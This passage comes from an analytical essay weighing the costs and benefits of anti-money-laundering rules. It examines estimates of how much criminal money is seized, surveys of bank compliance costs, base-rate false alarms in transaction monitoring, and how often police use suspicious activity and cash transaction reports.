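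Europol published a higher estimate in 2023, putting seizures at 2.2 to 4.4 percent of the revenue from nine criminal markets. The range is wide because nobody knows the revenue. Seizures of €4.1 billion a year, the total that EU bodies now quote, would be 4.4 percent of about €93 billion or 2.2 percent of about €186 billion. The increase since the first survey doesn't prove that police got better at seizing money, because Europol measured both seizures and revenue differently this time.

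EU bodies still quoted 2 percent, but what the figure referred to kept changing. *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reported that in 2020 the European Commission still gave both of Europol's original rates, rounded to 2 percent frozen and 1 percent confiscated. EPPO (2024) wrote that the €4.1 billion was at best less than 2 percent of organized crime's yearly proceeds. That would require proceeds of more than €205 billion a year, which is above the top of Europol's range.

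By January 2026 the 2 percent was being described as a confiscation rate. A working paper from Cyprus, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, said that the EU confiscated less than 2 percent of criminal proceeds and that organized crime had an income of at least €139 billion a year, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. The Commission's web page *Confiscation and asset recovery* gives the same figure but calls it profit. A drug dealer's profit is much lower than their income because they have to pay for the drugs.

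Dividing the €4.1 billion by €139 billion gives a seizure rate of just under 3 percent. If authorities still confiscate about half as much as they seize, as in Europol's first survey, the confiscation rate would be around 1.5 percent. The claim of "less than 2 percent confiscated" may therefore be true, but it depends on a ratio more than ten years old.

### Binance's 11 percent

The highest figure comes from Binance, a crypto exchange with a stake in the answer. Its research arm reported in May 2026 that police and private firms had seized or frozen about 11 percent of illicit crypto transaction volume in 2025, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site. Binance called this 55 times the rate for traditional money and presented it as evidence that crypto is a bad place to hide criminal funds.

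Binance seems to have got the figure of 55 by dividing 11 by UNODC's 0.2, so it compared crypto in 2025 with all laundered money some fifteen years earlier. The two fractions also have different denominators, since UNODC used money available for laundering and Binance used the volume of illicit transactions.

Most of the 11 percent comes from about $15 billion in bitcoin seized from Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that American prosecutors linked to online fraud. According to Blockchain.News' *Binance Research*, the rate without that seizure falls to about ten times UNODC's, which is roughly 2 percent. EU bodies give a similar rate for ordinary money. A seizure that large may also include several years of earnings, while the denominator in Binance's rate covers only 2025.

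If $15 billion accounts for 9 of the 11 percentage points, Binance must have calculated its percentages from a total of around $167 billion. That is close to an estimate by TRM Labs, a firm that traces crypto payments, that illicit wallets received $158 billion in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported that another tracing firm, Chainalysis, put illicit crypto laundering that year at more than $82 billion. Measured against $82 billion, the same seizures would come to about 21 percent.

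Estimates of criminal crypto transactions are less reliable than they look. Anyone can see the transactions on a public blockchain, but analysts have to work out which wallets belong to criminals, and they keep finding more. Chainalysis first estimated illicit transactions in 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). A seizure rate based on the first estimate would have fallen by almost half. The firm's totals also generally exclude traditional crimes such as drug trafficking, even when the criminals are paid in crypto.

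The numerator of Binance's fraction combines police seizures with freezes by private companies. One of Binance's main examples is a joint unit of TRM Labs, the blockchain network Tron, and Tether, which issues a digital token pegged to the dollar. The unit says it has frozen more than $450 million since its launch.

Tracing firms have objected to Binance's statistics before. In late 2025, Binance announced that its direct exposure to illicit funds had fallen by 96 percent. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance’s clean-up claims left out key crime stats* reports that the firms whose data Binance had used pointed out that the analysis left out hacks and ransomware. Binance answered that those categories need different methods. The dispute is a good reason not to rely on the 11 percent figure until outsiders have reproduced it, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

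### What a low rate proves

Published estimates of the share of criminal money seized run from about 0.2 to 4.4 percent, excluding Binance's claim, and confiscation rates are lower still. Pol blames the policy for these low rates, but the car-wash case showed that money can also escape after a bank has done everything right.

Under an EU regulation, member states must enforce freezing and confiscation orders from one another's criminal courts. From 2021 to 2024 they recognized more than 800 confiscation orders but reported carrying out only 370, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026). The actual number carried out may be higher, because two countries sent no data and six more sent incomplete data. But seven countries said they had received freezing orders for property that had disappeared or that they could not find.

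The interception rate can also overstate how well banks police money laundering, because it includes money seized without their help, such as cash that police find when they stop a van.

Pietschmann and Walker report that police and customs seize more than 40 percent of the world's cocaine and more than 20 percent of its opiates, much larger shares than the authorities seize of criminal money. They attribute the gap to many countries carrying out the international rules on laundering badly, and consider the rules themselves adequate. FATF takes the same view.

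The comparison is less damning than it looks. The cocaine figure is probably too high, as Drug Policy Facts explains, because several agencies may each report the same seizure at sea. Officials also usually don't know the purity of what they seize, while production estimates assume pure cocaine. Losing cocaine is also much cheaper than losing money. Cocaine sold for $85 billion in 2009 but cost only about $1 billion to produce, so a trafficker can replace a shipment lost near the source for a small part of its street value, whereas a trafficker who loses cash loses its full value.

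The cocaine trade also shows that a high seizure rate does not prove enforcement is working. Even if the true rate is well under 40 percent, traffickers lose a far larger share of their cocaine than of their money, and they still supply a huge market.

Deterrence makes the rate even harder to interpret, because controls that deter some criminals could push it down. Suppose that stricter checks scare off careless launderers and leave only the skilled ones. Police would then catch a smaller share of a smaller amount of money, so the rate would fall even though the controls had reduced laundering. Europol similarly cautioned against reading too much into seizure trends, since a fall might mean that criminals had become better at hiding money or that a country had a well-established recovery system. None of this is evidence that the controls deter anyone.

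The rate also leaves out convictions, although Pietschmann and Walker say anti-laundering laws exist mainly to let the authorities trace money to the crimes behind it and break up the groups responsible.

At Europol's confiscation rate of 1.1 percent, a criminal business that takes in €1 million a year loses €11,000 of it on average. The average would be the same if every business lost 1.1 percent or if one in 90 lost everything and the rest lost nothing, but the second possibility might well frighten people more.

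The 1.1 percent figure probably understates how much criminals lose. Criminals have expenses, and if these take up half of their revenue, the state confiscates 2.2 percent of their profits. The state also can't confiscate money that they have already spent. In Pietschmann and Walker's model of the cocaine trade, traffickers spend about 38 percent of their profits on themselves and have 62 percent left to launder. Applying that share to all crime, as an illustration, would raise the rate to only about 3.5 percent of what criminals have left.

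So the low seizure rate is strong evidence that governments are not yet achieving FATF's goal of taking the profit out of crime. It is much weaker evidence on whether bank checks help catch people, or whether the risk of getting caught deters others.

The Transnational Institute's *Drug law enforcement financial investigation strategies* notes that little is known about how seizure or confiscation affects the price and supply of drugs. The only effect it mentions is that losing assets upsets offenders, who then find it harder to regain their reputation. A loss too small to show up in any national figure may still put a dealer out of business if it leaves them unable to pay a supplier.

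## What compliance costs and who pays

A system that takes only a small share of criminal money might still be worth having if it were cheap. The best-known figures behind the critics' "hundreds of billions" come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells banks data and software for checking customers. The company used surveys to estimate the worldwide cost of compliance at about $214 billion for 2020, $274 billion for 2022 and $206 billion for 2023, which seems to be its latest published worldwide figure.

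These totals cover "financial crime compliance," which includes checking names against sanctions lists and, at least in the British edition, some checks against fraud, as well as anti-money-laundering work.

### How a thousand interviews become $200 billion

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2021) surveyed 1,015 people who oversee compliance at banks, insurers and investment firms. For each country, it multiplied the average spending of firms of each type and size by the estimated number of such firms, then added up the results. For example, if the big banks surveyed in a country spent an average of $20 million each, and the country had 100 big banks, the study would add $2 billion to the total.

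The study covered 26 countries, so it had about 40 respondents per country. It left out China, Japan and Switzerland, so the true worldwide cost could be higher. But some of the results are hard to believe. Germany came out at $57.1 billion and the United States at $35.2 billion, although the American economy is about five times as large and, by the study's own count, the United States has more financial institutions. The German total is high because larger German firms reported spending an average of $51.6 million each, compared with $20.5 million for larger American firms.

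The fall after 2022 is even harder to explain. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) reported that costs had risen at nearly all firms over the past year, yet its worldwide total was a quarter lower than the 2022 total. The company also gave each region's cost relative to that of the United States and Canada. Those ratios imply about $85 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the 2020 figures add up to $157 billion. The two editions may have covered different countries. But a region's spending can hardly fall by almost half while nearly every firm spends more, so a change in the method or the sample is the likelier cause.

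The estimate for Canada also fell, from $6.8 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2023, although 98 percent of the institutions surveyed in the United States and Canada reported higher costs. Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), the North American part of the survey, put the cost at $59 billion for the United States and $61 billion for the two countries together. Only about 32 of its 160 respondents worked in Canada.

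Forrester got its totals by taking the average cost that respondents reported and multiplying it by the number of institutions. Most American banks and credit unions are small, but 62 percent of the respondents worked at institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, and none worked at one with less than $100 million. Unless the researchers corrected for this, which they don't mention in their published note, the $61 billion is much too high.

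The British figure is easier to check because LexisNexis published the whole calculation. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance 2024* (2024) put British spending in 2023 at £38.3 billion, drawing on 254 respondents and research by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The researchers assigned £6.8 million to each of 750 medium-sized firms and £130 million to each of 255 large ones. The large firms account for £33 billion, so the total depends mostly on the £130 million figure.

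A typical large respondent, with £30 billion in assets, spends an estimated £130 million a year on compliance. The researchers applied that figure to every firm with yearly revenue above £50 million, so a firm with revenue of £51 million counts as spending £130 million a year.

The total probably also errs in the other direction, since the very largest banks must spend far more than a typical large firm. The same study puts average spending at £188 million per firm, and multiplying that by all 1,005 firms gives £189 billion, about five times the published total. Because the survey answers were so volatile, the researchers derived the £130 million by taking a figure from the previous year's survey and raising it by the growth that firms reported.

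LexisNexis sells ways to save money on compliance, so it has little reason to look for a lower estimate, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Forrester's first recommendation was that firms find the right compliance partner and use outside technology suppliers to cut labor costs.

People also drop the caveats when they repeat these numbers. *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Mayer Brown, puts the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance at more than $60 billion a year, citing a 2024 survey. This is Forrester's figure, which includes sanctions work and comes from interviews in May and June 2023.

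### What American auditors found

GAO's 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act examined a much smaller sample more closely. The auditors chose 11 banks and credit unions of very different sizes and estimated what each spent to meet each legal requirement in 2018. Total spending ranged from about $14,000 at a credit union with less than $50 million in assets to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion.

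Small institutions spent less on compliance than large ones, but it took a larger share of their operating expenses, about 2 percent at the three smallest compared with 0.6 percent at the three largest. Some of the difference comes from fixed costs, since even a bank with few customers needs procedures, training and an independent test of its program.

Other costs rise with the number of customers. When FinCEN began requiring banks to identify the people behind companies that open accounts, one very large bank spent an estimated $3.7 million preparing for the rule, including training about 4,000 employees. It opened more than 36,000 company accounts in 2018, so it spent roughly $100 per account. A tiny credit union that opened one such account spent less than $100.

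Customer checks took an average of 29 percent of the compliance budget, and reports to the government took 28 percent. Checking a new customer cost $15 on average. A currency transaction report cost between $3 and $12, but the cost of a suspicious activity report (SAR) ranged from $309 to $17,773. The bank with the most expensive SARs filed only two that year, both about possible fraud against older customers, and each took about 80 hours. The bank with the cheapest SARs mostly reported customers splitting up cash deposits, as the cousin did in the car-wash case, and spent less than two hours on each report.

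GAO warns that its 11 banks cannot represent the whole industry, and it left out fines, sanctions screening, and indirect costs such as office space. Its percentages still provide a rough check on the much larger survey figures. LexisNexis put American compliance costs at $26.4 billion for 2019. If that were 0.6 percent of operating expenses, as at GAO's three largest banks, American financial firms would have had operating expenses of $4.4 trillion, or about a fifth of the US economy. At 2 percent, the total would be a more plausible $1.3 trillion, but large banks do most of the business, so the true percentage should be closer to 0.6. The two studies count different things, which explains some of the gap, but the rest suggests that the LexisNexis figures are too high.

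### How long it takes to file a report

US agencies have to estimate how much time their forms take. In 2024 FinCEN proposed to renew the SAR form unchanged and estimated the work at 1.98 hours per report. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, answered that the true figure was 21.41 hours.

The institute surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Each divided the yearly working hours of its SAR staff by the number of SARs it filed. Those hours included reviewing alerts and investigating customers, even when the bank filed nothing. They did not include know-your-customer work or the design of the monitoring software.

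FinCEN's estimate and the banks' figure of 21.41 hours could both be about right, because FinCEN's covers the time it takes to write up a suspicion and the banks' also includes the time it takes to find one. At the banks GAO studied, monitoring and investigation made up about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the form only about 7 percent. Seven percent of 21.41 hours is 1.5 hours, which is close to FinCEN's estimate.

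GAO's cost figures offer some support for the banks. The two largest banks in its study paid $499 and $1,325 per suspicious activity report. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, uses $80.68 an hour as the cost of a compliance officer in its 2025 paperwork. At that rate, those sums would cover about 6 and 16 hours of work. Wages were lower in 2018, when the banks paid these costs, so the actual hours were probably a little higher.

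At FinCEN's figure of 1.98 hours per SAR and the FDIC's hourly rate, the 2.19 million SARs that banks, savings associations and credit unions filed in 2025 would have cost about $350 million. At the survey's 21.41 hours per SAR, they would have cost $3.8 billion, although smaller banks may need more or less time than the 15 very large banks surveyed.

The larger figure is the better measure of what the duty to report costs, because banks would not review most of those alerts if the law did not make them. A simpler form would save them only part of the smaller sum. However, if a bank reviewed the same alerts but filed half as many reports, the banks' measure, hours per SAR, would nearly double without anyone doing more work.

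### The surveys regulators are planning

American regulators have started trying to collect better figures. In September 2025 the FDIC proposed a voluntary survey of banks, and FinCEN followed later that month with one for other businesses covered by the rules, such as casinos, insurers and money transmitters.

The FDIC's draft survey asked each bank for its direct costs in 2024, what percentage of its operating expenses they made up, and what shares went to SARs and sanctions. It also asked how much the bank spent fighting financial crime beyond what the law requires. According to the FDIC's *Survey of the Costs of AML/CFT Compliance*, the agency expects 1,928 banks to spend eight hours each answering and will not publish individual responses.

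Even banks that want the survey doubt they can answer it precisely. The Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House Association (2025) told the FDIC that many departments, often sharing staff, do the work, and that the costs of sanctions and anti-money-laundering compliance are hard to separate when the same tools serve both. They also thought one year of figures could mislead, because costs vary so much from year to year.

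FinCEN at first expected 279,715 businesses to take part in its survey of compliance costs, according to American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*. It soon scaled back the plan, and by April 2026 it was proposing a pilot that would reach only money services businesses, through their trade associations, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026).

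Neither agency seems to have published results by early December 2026. Answering was voluntary, and both agencies say they may use the results to support deregulation, so a firm that finds the rules expensive has more reason to spend eight hours on the form than one that doesn't. Such firms may therefore be overrepresented in the results.

Regulators have also gone ahead without the results. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for customer checks that are meant to focus on the greatest threats and cut unnecessary burden, according to the FDIC (2026). Customer checks were the most expensive area on average at GAO's 11 banks, so there may well be savings there, but FinCEN doesn't yet have a good national estimate of their size.

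### Spending that banks would do anyway

These figures are all totals, but judging the law requires the added cost, which is what banks spend now minus what they would spend without the law. A bank lending to the car wash would want to know who owned it even if the law didn't require it to ask. It would have much less reason to ask whether the cash deposits were too large for a car wash, because the bank loses nothing when a drug dealer deposits money.

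The British study gives some idea of how much firms might still spend without the law. Fraud checks on new customers made up 11.5 percent of the £38.3 billion, and identity checks on those customers another 15.4 percent. If firms would do all of that work anyway, a little over a quarter of the total is not a cost of the law. Firms would probably also keep some of the transaction monitoring, which made up a further 12.4 percent, since unusual payments can be a sign that somebody has broken into an account.

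Without the law, firms might also do the same checks more cheaply. A bank could stop when another hour of checking costs more than the fraud it is likely to prevent, whereas now it may keep going so that it has a complete file to show its regulator. FinCEN's draft survey asks what it costs firms to use their anti-money-laundering systems for other purposes, such as fraud monitoring. The answers would help show how much the two kinds of work overlap, but firms would still have to guess what they would do if there were no law.

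### Costs that fall on other people

Banks can also save on compliance by turning customers away. GAO found that the 11 banks it reviewed generally did not try to recover compliance costs directly from customers, but limited access to some higher-risk products and services to keep those costs down. A bank's accounts include the saving but not the loss to customers, so a survey of compliance budgets can show costs falling while the rules do more damage.

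Many American states allow cannabis businesses, for example, but federal law has long banned the drug, so banks must run extra checks on these customers and file SARs about them. Banks told GAO that this burden was a major barrier to serving the industry (Sanneh, 2026, *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds*). A shop without a bank account has to handle more cash, which makes the shop easier to rob and its money harder to trace, even though the rules are meant to help trace money.

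Whole countries, such as South Sudan, can lose access in the same way. Nobody has a reliable worldwide total for such losses, and the compliance surveys don't include one.

The loss of privacy is even harder to price. FinCEN keeps records of people who made large cash deposits but are suspected of nothing, and the subject of a SAR cannot challenge it because the bank must keep it secret. People disagree about how much this matters, and no market price can settle the disagreement. An assessment of the system should still count the loss of privacy, even though nobody is billed for it.

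Taxpayers pay as well. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) frames the whole question as whether taxpayers get value for their money. The budget of a financial intelligence unit is only a small part of what they spend, since governments also pay for bank inspectors, detectives, prosecutors and courts. Much of this work would exist without the banks' duties, so here too the added cost is smaller than the total.

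### The trouble with comparing costs and seizures

Pol's ratio of compliance costs to recovered criminal money, more than a hundred to one, uses two doubtful numbers. The $300 billion in costs is higher than any of the three LexisNexis totals. The $3 billion in recoveries looks low, since EU authorities alone seize about €4.1 billion a year, although courts later return some of that. Costs of $206 billion and recoveries of $10 billion would still give a very poor ratio, about 21 to 1.

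But it compares a transfer of money with spending that uses up real resources. If a court confiscates $1 million from a drug dealer, the state gains what the dealer loses, so society as a whole is no better off yet. When a bank pays an analyst to review alerts for a year, the analyst cannot spend that year doing other work.

A seizure benefits society when it puts a dealer out of business or persuades someone else not to become one. Returning money to a fraud victim also has a value beyond the dollar amount, since most people think the victim has a right to the money and the thief does not. Any of these benefits may be larger or smaller than the amount seized.

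The ratio of spending to seizures can be badly misleading because it doesn't measure how much crime a program prevents. A hypothetical program that spent $3 billion and seized $300 billion would look superb, even if every criminal carried on as before and it had only moved money around. If a program deterred a large number of people from crime, it could be good value even after spending $300 billion and seizing nothing.

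Fines on banks are also transfers. Marginal Revolution quotes Pol as listing another $8 billion a year in penalties in addition to compliance costs. Banks lose this money but governments receive it, so it should not be counted as a cost to society.

### How much crime would have to fall

A better test is how much crime the system would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The break-even reduction in crime is the system's yearly cost divided by the yearly harm that crime does. Pietschmann and Walker estimated criminal proceeds of $2.1 trillion. If crime does at least that much harm, a system that costs $206 billion pays for itself by reducing crime by about 10 percent.

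Both numbers are uncertain, so it helps to test each at half and double its estimated value. The cost could be half the estimate if banks would do much of the work without being required to, or double if the uncounted harm to customers and poor countries is as large as the compliance bill.

| Yearly cost | Harm of $1.05 trillion | Harm of $2.1 trillion | Harm of $4.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $103 billion | 10 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent |
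| $206 billion | 20 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| $412 billion | 39 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |

The weakest assumption is that harm is at least as large as proceeds. If seizures are only transfers, then theft is partly a transfer too, because the thief gains what the victim loses. Most people would give the thief's gain no weight, so the victim's whole loss would count as harm. In drug sales, the buyer chose to pay, so the harm lies in addiction, violence and corruption, and it could be much more or much less than the price of the drugs.

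The harm from a crime can easily exceed its proceeds. A burglar may break a $500 window to steal a television and sell it for $50, and a ransomware gang that collects $1 million may have shut a hospital for a week. But Pietschmann and Walker's estimate covers many kinds of crime, and bank checks can affect only some of them. If the controls affected only drug trafficking and other transnational organized crime, which produce $580 billion available for laundering, and the harm equaled that sum, the break-even point would be about 36 percent.

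Two technical corrections, however, lower the break-even point. The $2.1 trillion is what criminals made with controls already in place, so it excludes the proceeds those controls prevented. Adding them back lowers the break-even point from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The estimate is also for 2009, while the cost is for 2023. If criminal proceeds stayed at 3.6 percent of world GDP, they had reached about $3.8 trillion by 2023, and a fall of a little over 5 percent would be enough to cover the cost.

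The British figures look much worse. *UK Firms Spend £21.4k Per Hour Fighting Financial Crime and Fraud* (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2024) compares its £38.3 billion estimate of compliance costs with an official estimate that criminals launder at least £36 billion a year in the United Kingdom. If crime did £36 billion of harm, the controls would cost more than they saved even if they ended it completely. However, the official figure is a minimum, and the cost figure rests on the assumption that firms with £51 million in revenue spend £130 million on compliance. These problems suggest that the two figures shouldn't be compared, and they make the comparison weak evidence that British controls waste money.

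A system that passed this test could still be wasting money at the margin, as Judge and Kashyap suspect. It could also prevent less crime per dollar than hiring more detectives, which Bullough would prefer.

European authorities confiscate about 1 percent of criminal proceeds, so confiscation cannot cut crime by 10 percent just by removing money. Most of that fall would have to come from convictions that stop criminals from operating, and from people who give up a crime, or never start, because the money would be too hard to use.

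## False alarms and the use police make of bank reports

If most of the system's benefit has to come from convictions and deterrence, that benefit depends heavily on whether banks send the police anything they can use. Critics say that the system mostly produces false positives, but they use that term for three different events: bank staff review an alert and close it without filing anything, a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) that no investigator ever uses, or a lawful customer comes under suspicion. Any of these can happen without the others. A closed alert takes some staff time and the customer never hears about it, while an unused report may describe a real drug dealer whom nobody had time to pursue.

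### Why most alerts are wrong

Even good software raises mostly false alarms when looking for something rare. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is criminal, and that a bank's software catches 90 percent of criminal payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of a million payments, 100 are criminal, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful payments, so less than 1 percent of its 10,089 alerts are correct. The same arithmetic would apply to a compute provider looking for a few dangerous customers.

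Catching more of the criminal payments barely raises the share of alerts that are right. Even if the software caught all 100, only about 1 percent of its alerts would be right. Flagging fewer lawful payments helps much more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, about 8 percent of its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right, it could flag only about one lawful payment in 11,000.

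Human review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose analysts review the 10,089 alerts and correctly judge nine out of ten criminal payments and nine out of ten lawful ones. They would report 81 criminal payments and about 1,000 lawful ones, so more than 90 percent of their reports would still be about lawful payments.

### From 16 million alerts to a police inquiry

People who work in compliance often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false positives. Some of the best public evidence for this comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 large American banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. If each SAR came from one alert, staff closed 96 percent of the alerts without filing. But a SAR can draw on several alerts, and if the average was two, staff closed 92 percent without filing.

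The usual claim that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false alarms is about right if a false alarm means an alert that staff close. It doesn't show that the same share of customers were innocent, because nobody checked, and some may have been launderers who gave a plausible explanation.

Some of the banks also recorded inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank 4 percent of SARs led to one. At that rate, all 640,000 SARs would have led to about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts.

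This figure is very rough. The median is the rate at the middle bank, and the overall rate could be quite different if the banks that file the most SARs hear from the police unusually often or rarely. The figure also leaves out banks that don't log inquiries. Some SARs start with a tip from a branch employee rather than an alert. And an inquiry doesn't prove that the customer committed a crime.

The biggest problem with using inquiries to banks to measure police use of SARs is that an investigator can read a SAR in FinCEN's database and never contact the bank. FinCEN said in December 2019 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 percent of all SARs, according to GAO's 2020 report. At the median bank in the survey, 4 percent led to an inquiry. Both figures could be accurate if investigators read many SARs but contact the bank about only a few.

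Some of this reviewing is systematic. Teams of federal, state and local officers, which together cover all 94 federal judicial districts, go through the SARs filed in their areas. The FBI runs software over every report and emails agents each month about new ones relevant to their open cases. Every SAR therefore gets at least a computer search, which is much less thorough than an investigation but means it would be wrong to say that police ignore 96 percent of SARs.

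### Cash reports that nobody opens

The evidence that the government collects too much is stronger for currency transaction reports (CTRs), the routine reports on large cash transactions. Firms filed more than 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. GAO found that by the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4 percent of these CTRs in FinCEN's search portal, and had accessed most of that 5.4 percent only once.

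Access records can overstate how much police use the reports. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at a time from the portal, which counts them all as accessed. At the criminal investigation division of the IRS, the federal tax agency, the internal system logs a CTR as accessed whenever someone loads a page that includes it, even if they were looking at something else.

The portal's records can also understate how much agencies use the reports. Investigators can read parts of a CTR on the results screen without leaving a record, and several agencies copy the reports into their own systems and do much of their work with them there. Including the records it could get from those systems, GAO found that agencies accessed about 4 million of the 167 million CTRs in fiscal 2023, or less than 3 percent.

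Agencies look at some kinds of CTR more often than others. In fiscal 2023, agencies other than the FBI accessed 9.8 percent of recent CTRs from money services businesses but only 2.7 percent of those from banks and credit unions. These agencies rarely looked at CTRs about gas stations and grocery stores, which take in a lot of cash for innocent reasons. Officials at three federal agencies told GAO that they would support exempting more businesses of this kind.

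A report that investigators often access isn't necessarily useful, though. They accessed 52 percent of the CTRs naming more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of those naming one to five. Reports with many names turn up in more searches, and officials complained that they are hard to interpret and produce false matches.

GAO also surveyed the agencies that can search the database directly, and 60 percent of them responded. It estimated that 96 percent had used CTRs in the past three years and that 91 percent considered them important to their cases. But 90 percent could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Most agencies could apparently manage with far fewer CTRs.

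If the $10,000 threshold had kept up with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs each year since 2014. Police would have lost some cases. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that in most investigations based solely on a CTR, the main subject had at least one CTR for less than $20,000. But according to GAO, only about 35 IRS cases a year began with a CTR between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every half a million CTRs filed.

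In some places FinCEN has lowered the threshold instead. Until March 2027, money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The extra reports at least come from the kind of business whose CTRs investigators look at most often.

### What investigators say

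Defenders of the system rely mainly on what investigators say about the reports and on how often the reports turn up in their cases. For its 2020 report, GAO surveyed staff at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. It estimated that 72 percent of the staff who conducted investigations from 2015 through 2018 used SARs, CTRs or similar reports in that work, compared with 44 percent of those who worked on prosecutions. The figure for prosecutions may be too low because SARs are confidential, so a prosecutor may receive the bank records that a SAR led to without knowing that the SAR exists.

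Investigators used the reports far more for some crimes than for others. GAO estimates that 89 percent of staff who worked on fraud used them for that work, compared with 74 percent for drug trafficking, 27 percent for human trafficking and 25 percent for human smuggling. The reports can also help suspects, since 61 percent of staff who used them in investigations at least occasionally found one that helped them drop or narrow a case.

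The survey covered agencies that use the reports heavily. The six agencies made more than half of law enforcement's case-specific searches of FinCEN's database in 2018, while GAO found that many local police forces didn't use it at all. Also, 57 percent of the people surveyed answered, and those who like the reports may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them. But even if none of the investigators who didn't answer had ever used a report, about 40 percent of those surveyed would have.

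FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded in fiscal 2025, and 91 percent of those who search the reports called them valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of these results, and GAO had found FinCEN's earlier surveys unreliable. FinCEN also counted 63.9 million searches that year, but that is a poor measure of how many people read the reports, because more than 61 million of the searches took place in agencies' own systems, and some agencies search automatically.

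### How many matches are coincidences

The most impressive figure comes from the IRS. Of the investigations it recommended for prosecution in fiscal 2023 through 2025, 88.6 percent had at least one report on the main subject. But the figure includes every match, whether or not anyone used the report, and some suspects would appear in such a large database by chance.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison with people who had similar incomes and businesses but were not under investigation. The 88.6 percent figure would mean very little if 80 percent of those people also had a report, but a great deal if only 20 percent did.

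For businesses, the chance of a match could be high. GAO counted nearly 11 million business customers in CTRs filed in fiscal 2023, though it may have counted some more than once. If a lawful business had a one in five chance of appearing in a CTR each year, independent of other years, 67 percent of such businesses would appear at least once in five years. The true share would be lower because the same restaurants and shops tend to appear every year.

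Coincidence is less likely to explain the overlap between SARs and IRS investigations. In fiscal 2025, 79.7 percent of the investigations the IRS opened had a SAR on the main subject. Firms file about 4.8 million SARs a year, and the United States has roughly 270 million adults. Even if every SAR named two people who had never appeared in one before, a decade of SARs would include only about 36 percent of adults.

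However, people suspected of tax crimes are more likely than typical adults to own businesses and move a lot of money, which gives banks more to notice. The investigation can also lead to a SAR, since a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer may review the account and file one.

Coincidence probably doesn't explain most of the matches between bank reports and the FBI's organized crime and drug investigations. In fiscal 2025, SARs or CTRs were linked to 47.6 percent of active investigations in that program and 15.1 percent in the international terrorism program. If every match in the terrorism cases were a coincidence, and drug suspects were equally likely to match by chance, coincidence would explain less than a third of the matches in the drug program. The second assumption is shaky because drug dealers handle more cash, so the true share could be higher.

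A better measure of what the reports add is the share of investigations that start with one. At the IRS, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 did, and nearly nine in ten of those started with a SAR. The share is probably lower elsewhere, since in GAO's survey IRS investigators used the reports more than staff at any of the other five agencies did. In most cases, then, investigators already had a suspect, and the reports could only help them learn more.

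### Whether an unread report is wasted

An unread report can still be worth keeping if somebody may need it later. The base-rate problem is much smaller for a detective who already has a suspect. Bank software has to find one criminal payment among 10,000, while the detective in the car-wash case has the cousin's name and wants to know where he or she banks. A SAR about five deposits of $9,500 would be very useful to that detective, even though a SAR picked at random would probably be useless.

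An investigator may also need many reports to build one case. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, about 440 per case, in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards. These were among the best cases of the year, so ordinary cases surely involve far fewer reports. But if a case is built from hundreds of small facts, it makes little sense to ask which single report led to the conviction.

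Reports become less useful with age. Agencies had accessed 5.7 percent of CTRs in the portal within three years of filing, and only 7.6 percent of CTRs from 2014, which they had nine years to look at. Until June 2024, FinCEN kept CTRs searchable indefinitely, so it was storing many old records about lawful people to allow a small number of late searches.

The duty to file CTRs can help police even when nobody reads them. Officials told GAO that criminals try to avoid CTRs and are easier to catch as a result. In the car-wash case, the cousin's split deposits triggered the bank's filter. If there had been no threshold, the cousin could have deposited all the money at once and attracted much less attention. Firms reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 through 2023.

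On the other hand, adding reports can make a database worse. Every report about a lawful person is another possible false match, and somebody has to pay for it. FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut CTRs by 65 percent and SARs by 21 percent in 2018. Police agencies objected that they would lose information. No doubt they would, but there is no good estimate of how many cases they would lose, especially for SARs.

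### Lawful customers under suspicion

There is no reliable count of lawful customers who come under suspicion, and the number of SARs is a poor substitute. Some SARs are about customers who are victims of fraud, and many repeat earlier reports about the same person. A customer may also be guilty even if police never use the SAR about them.

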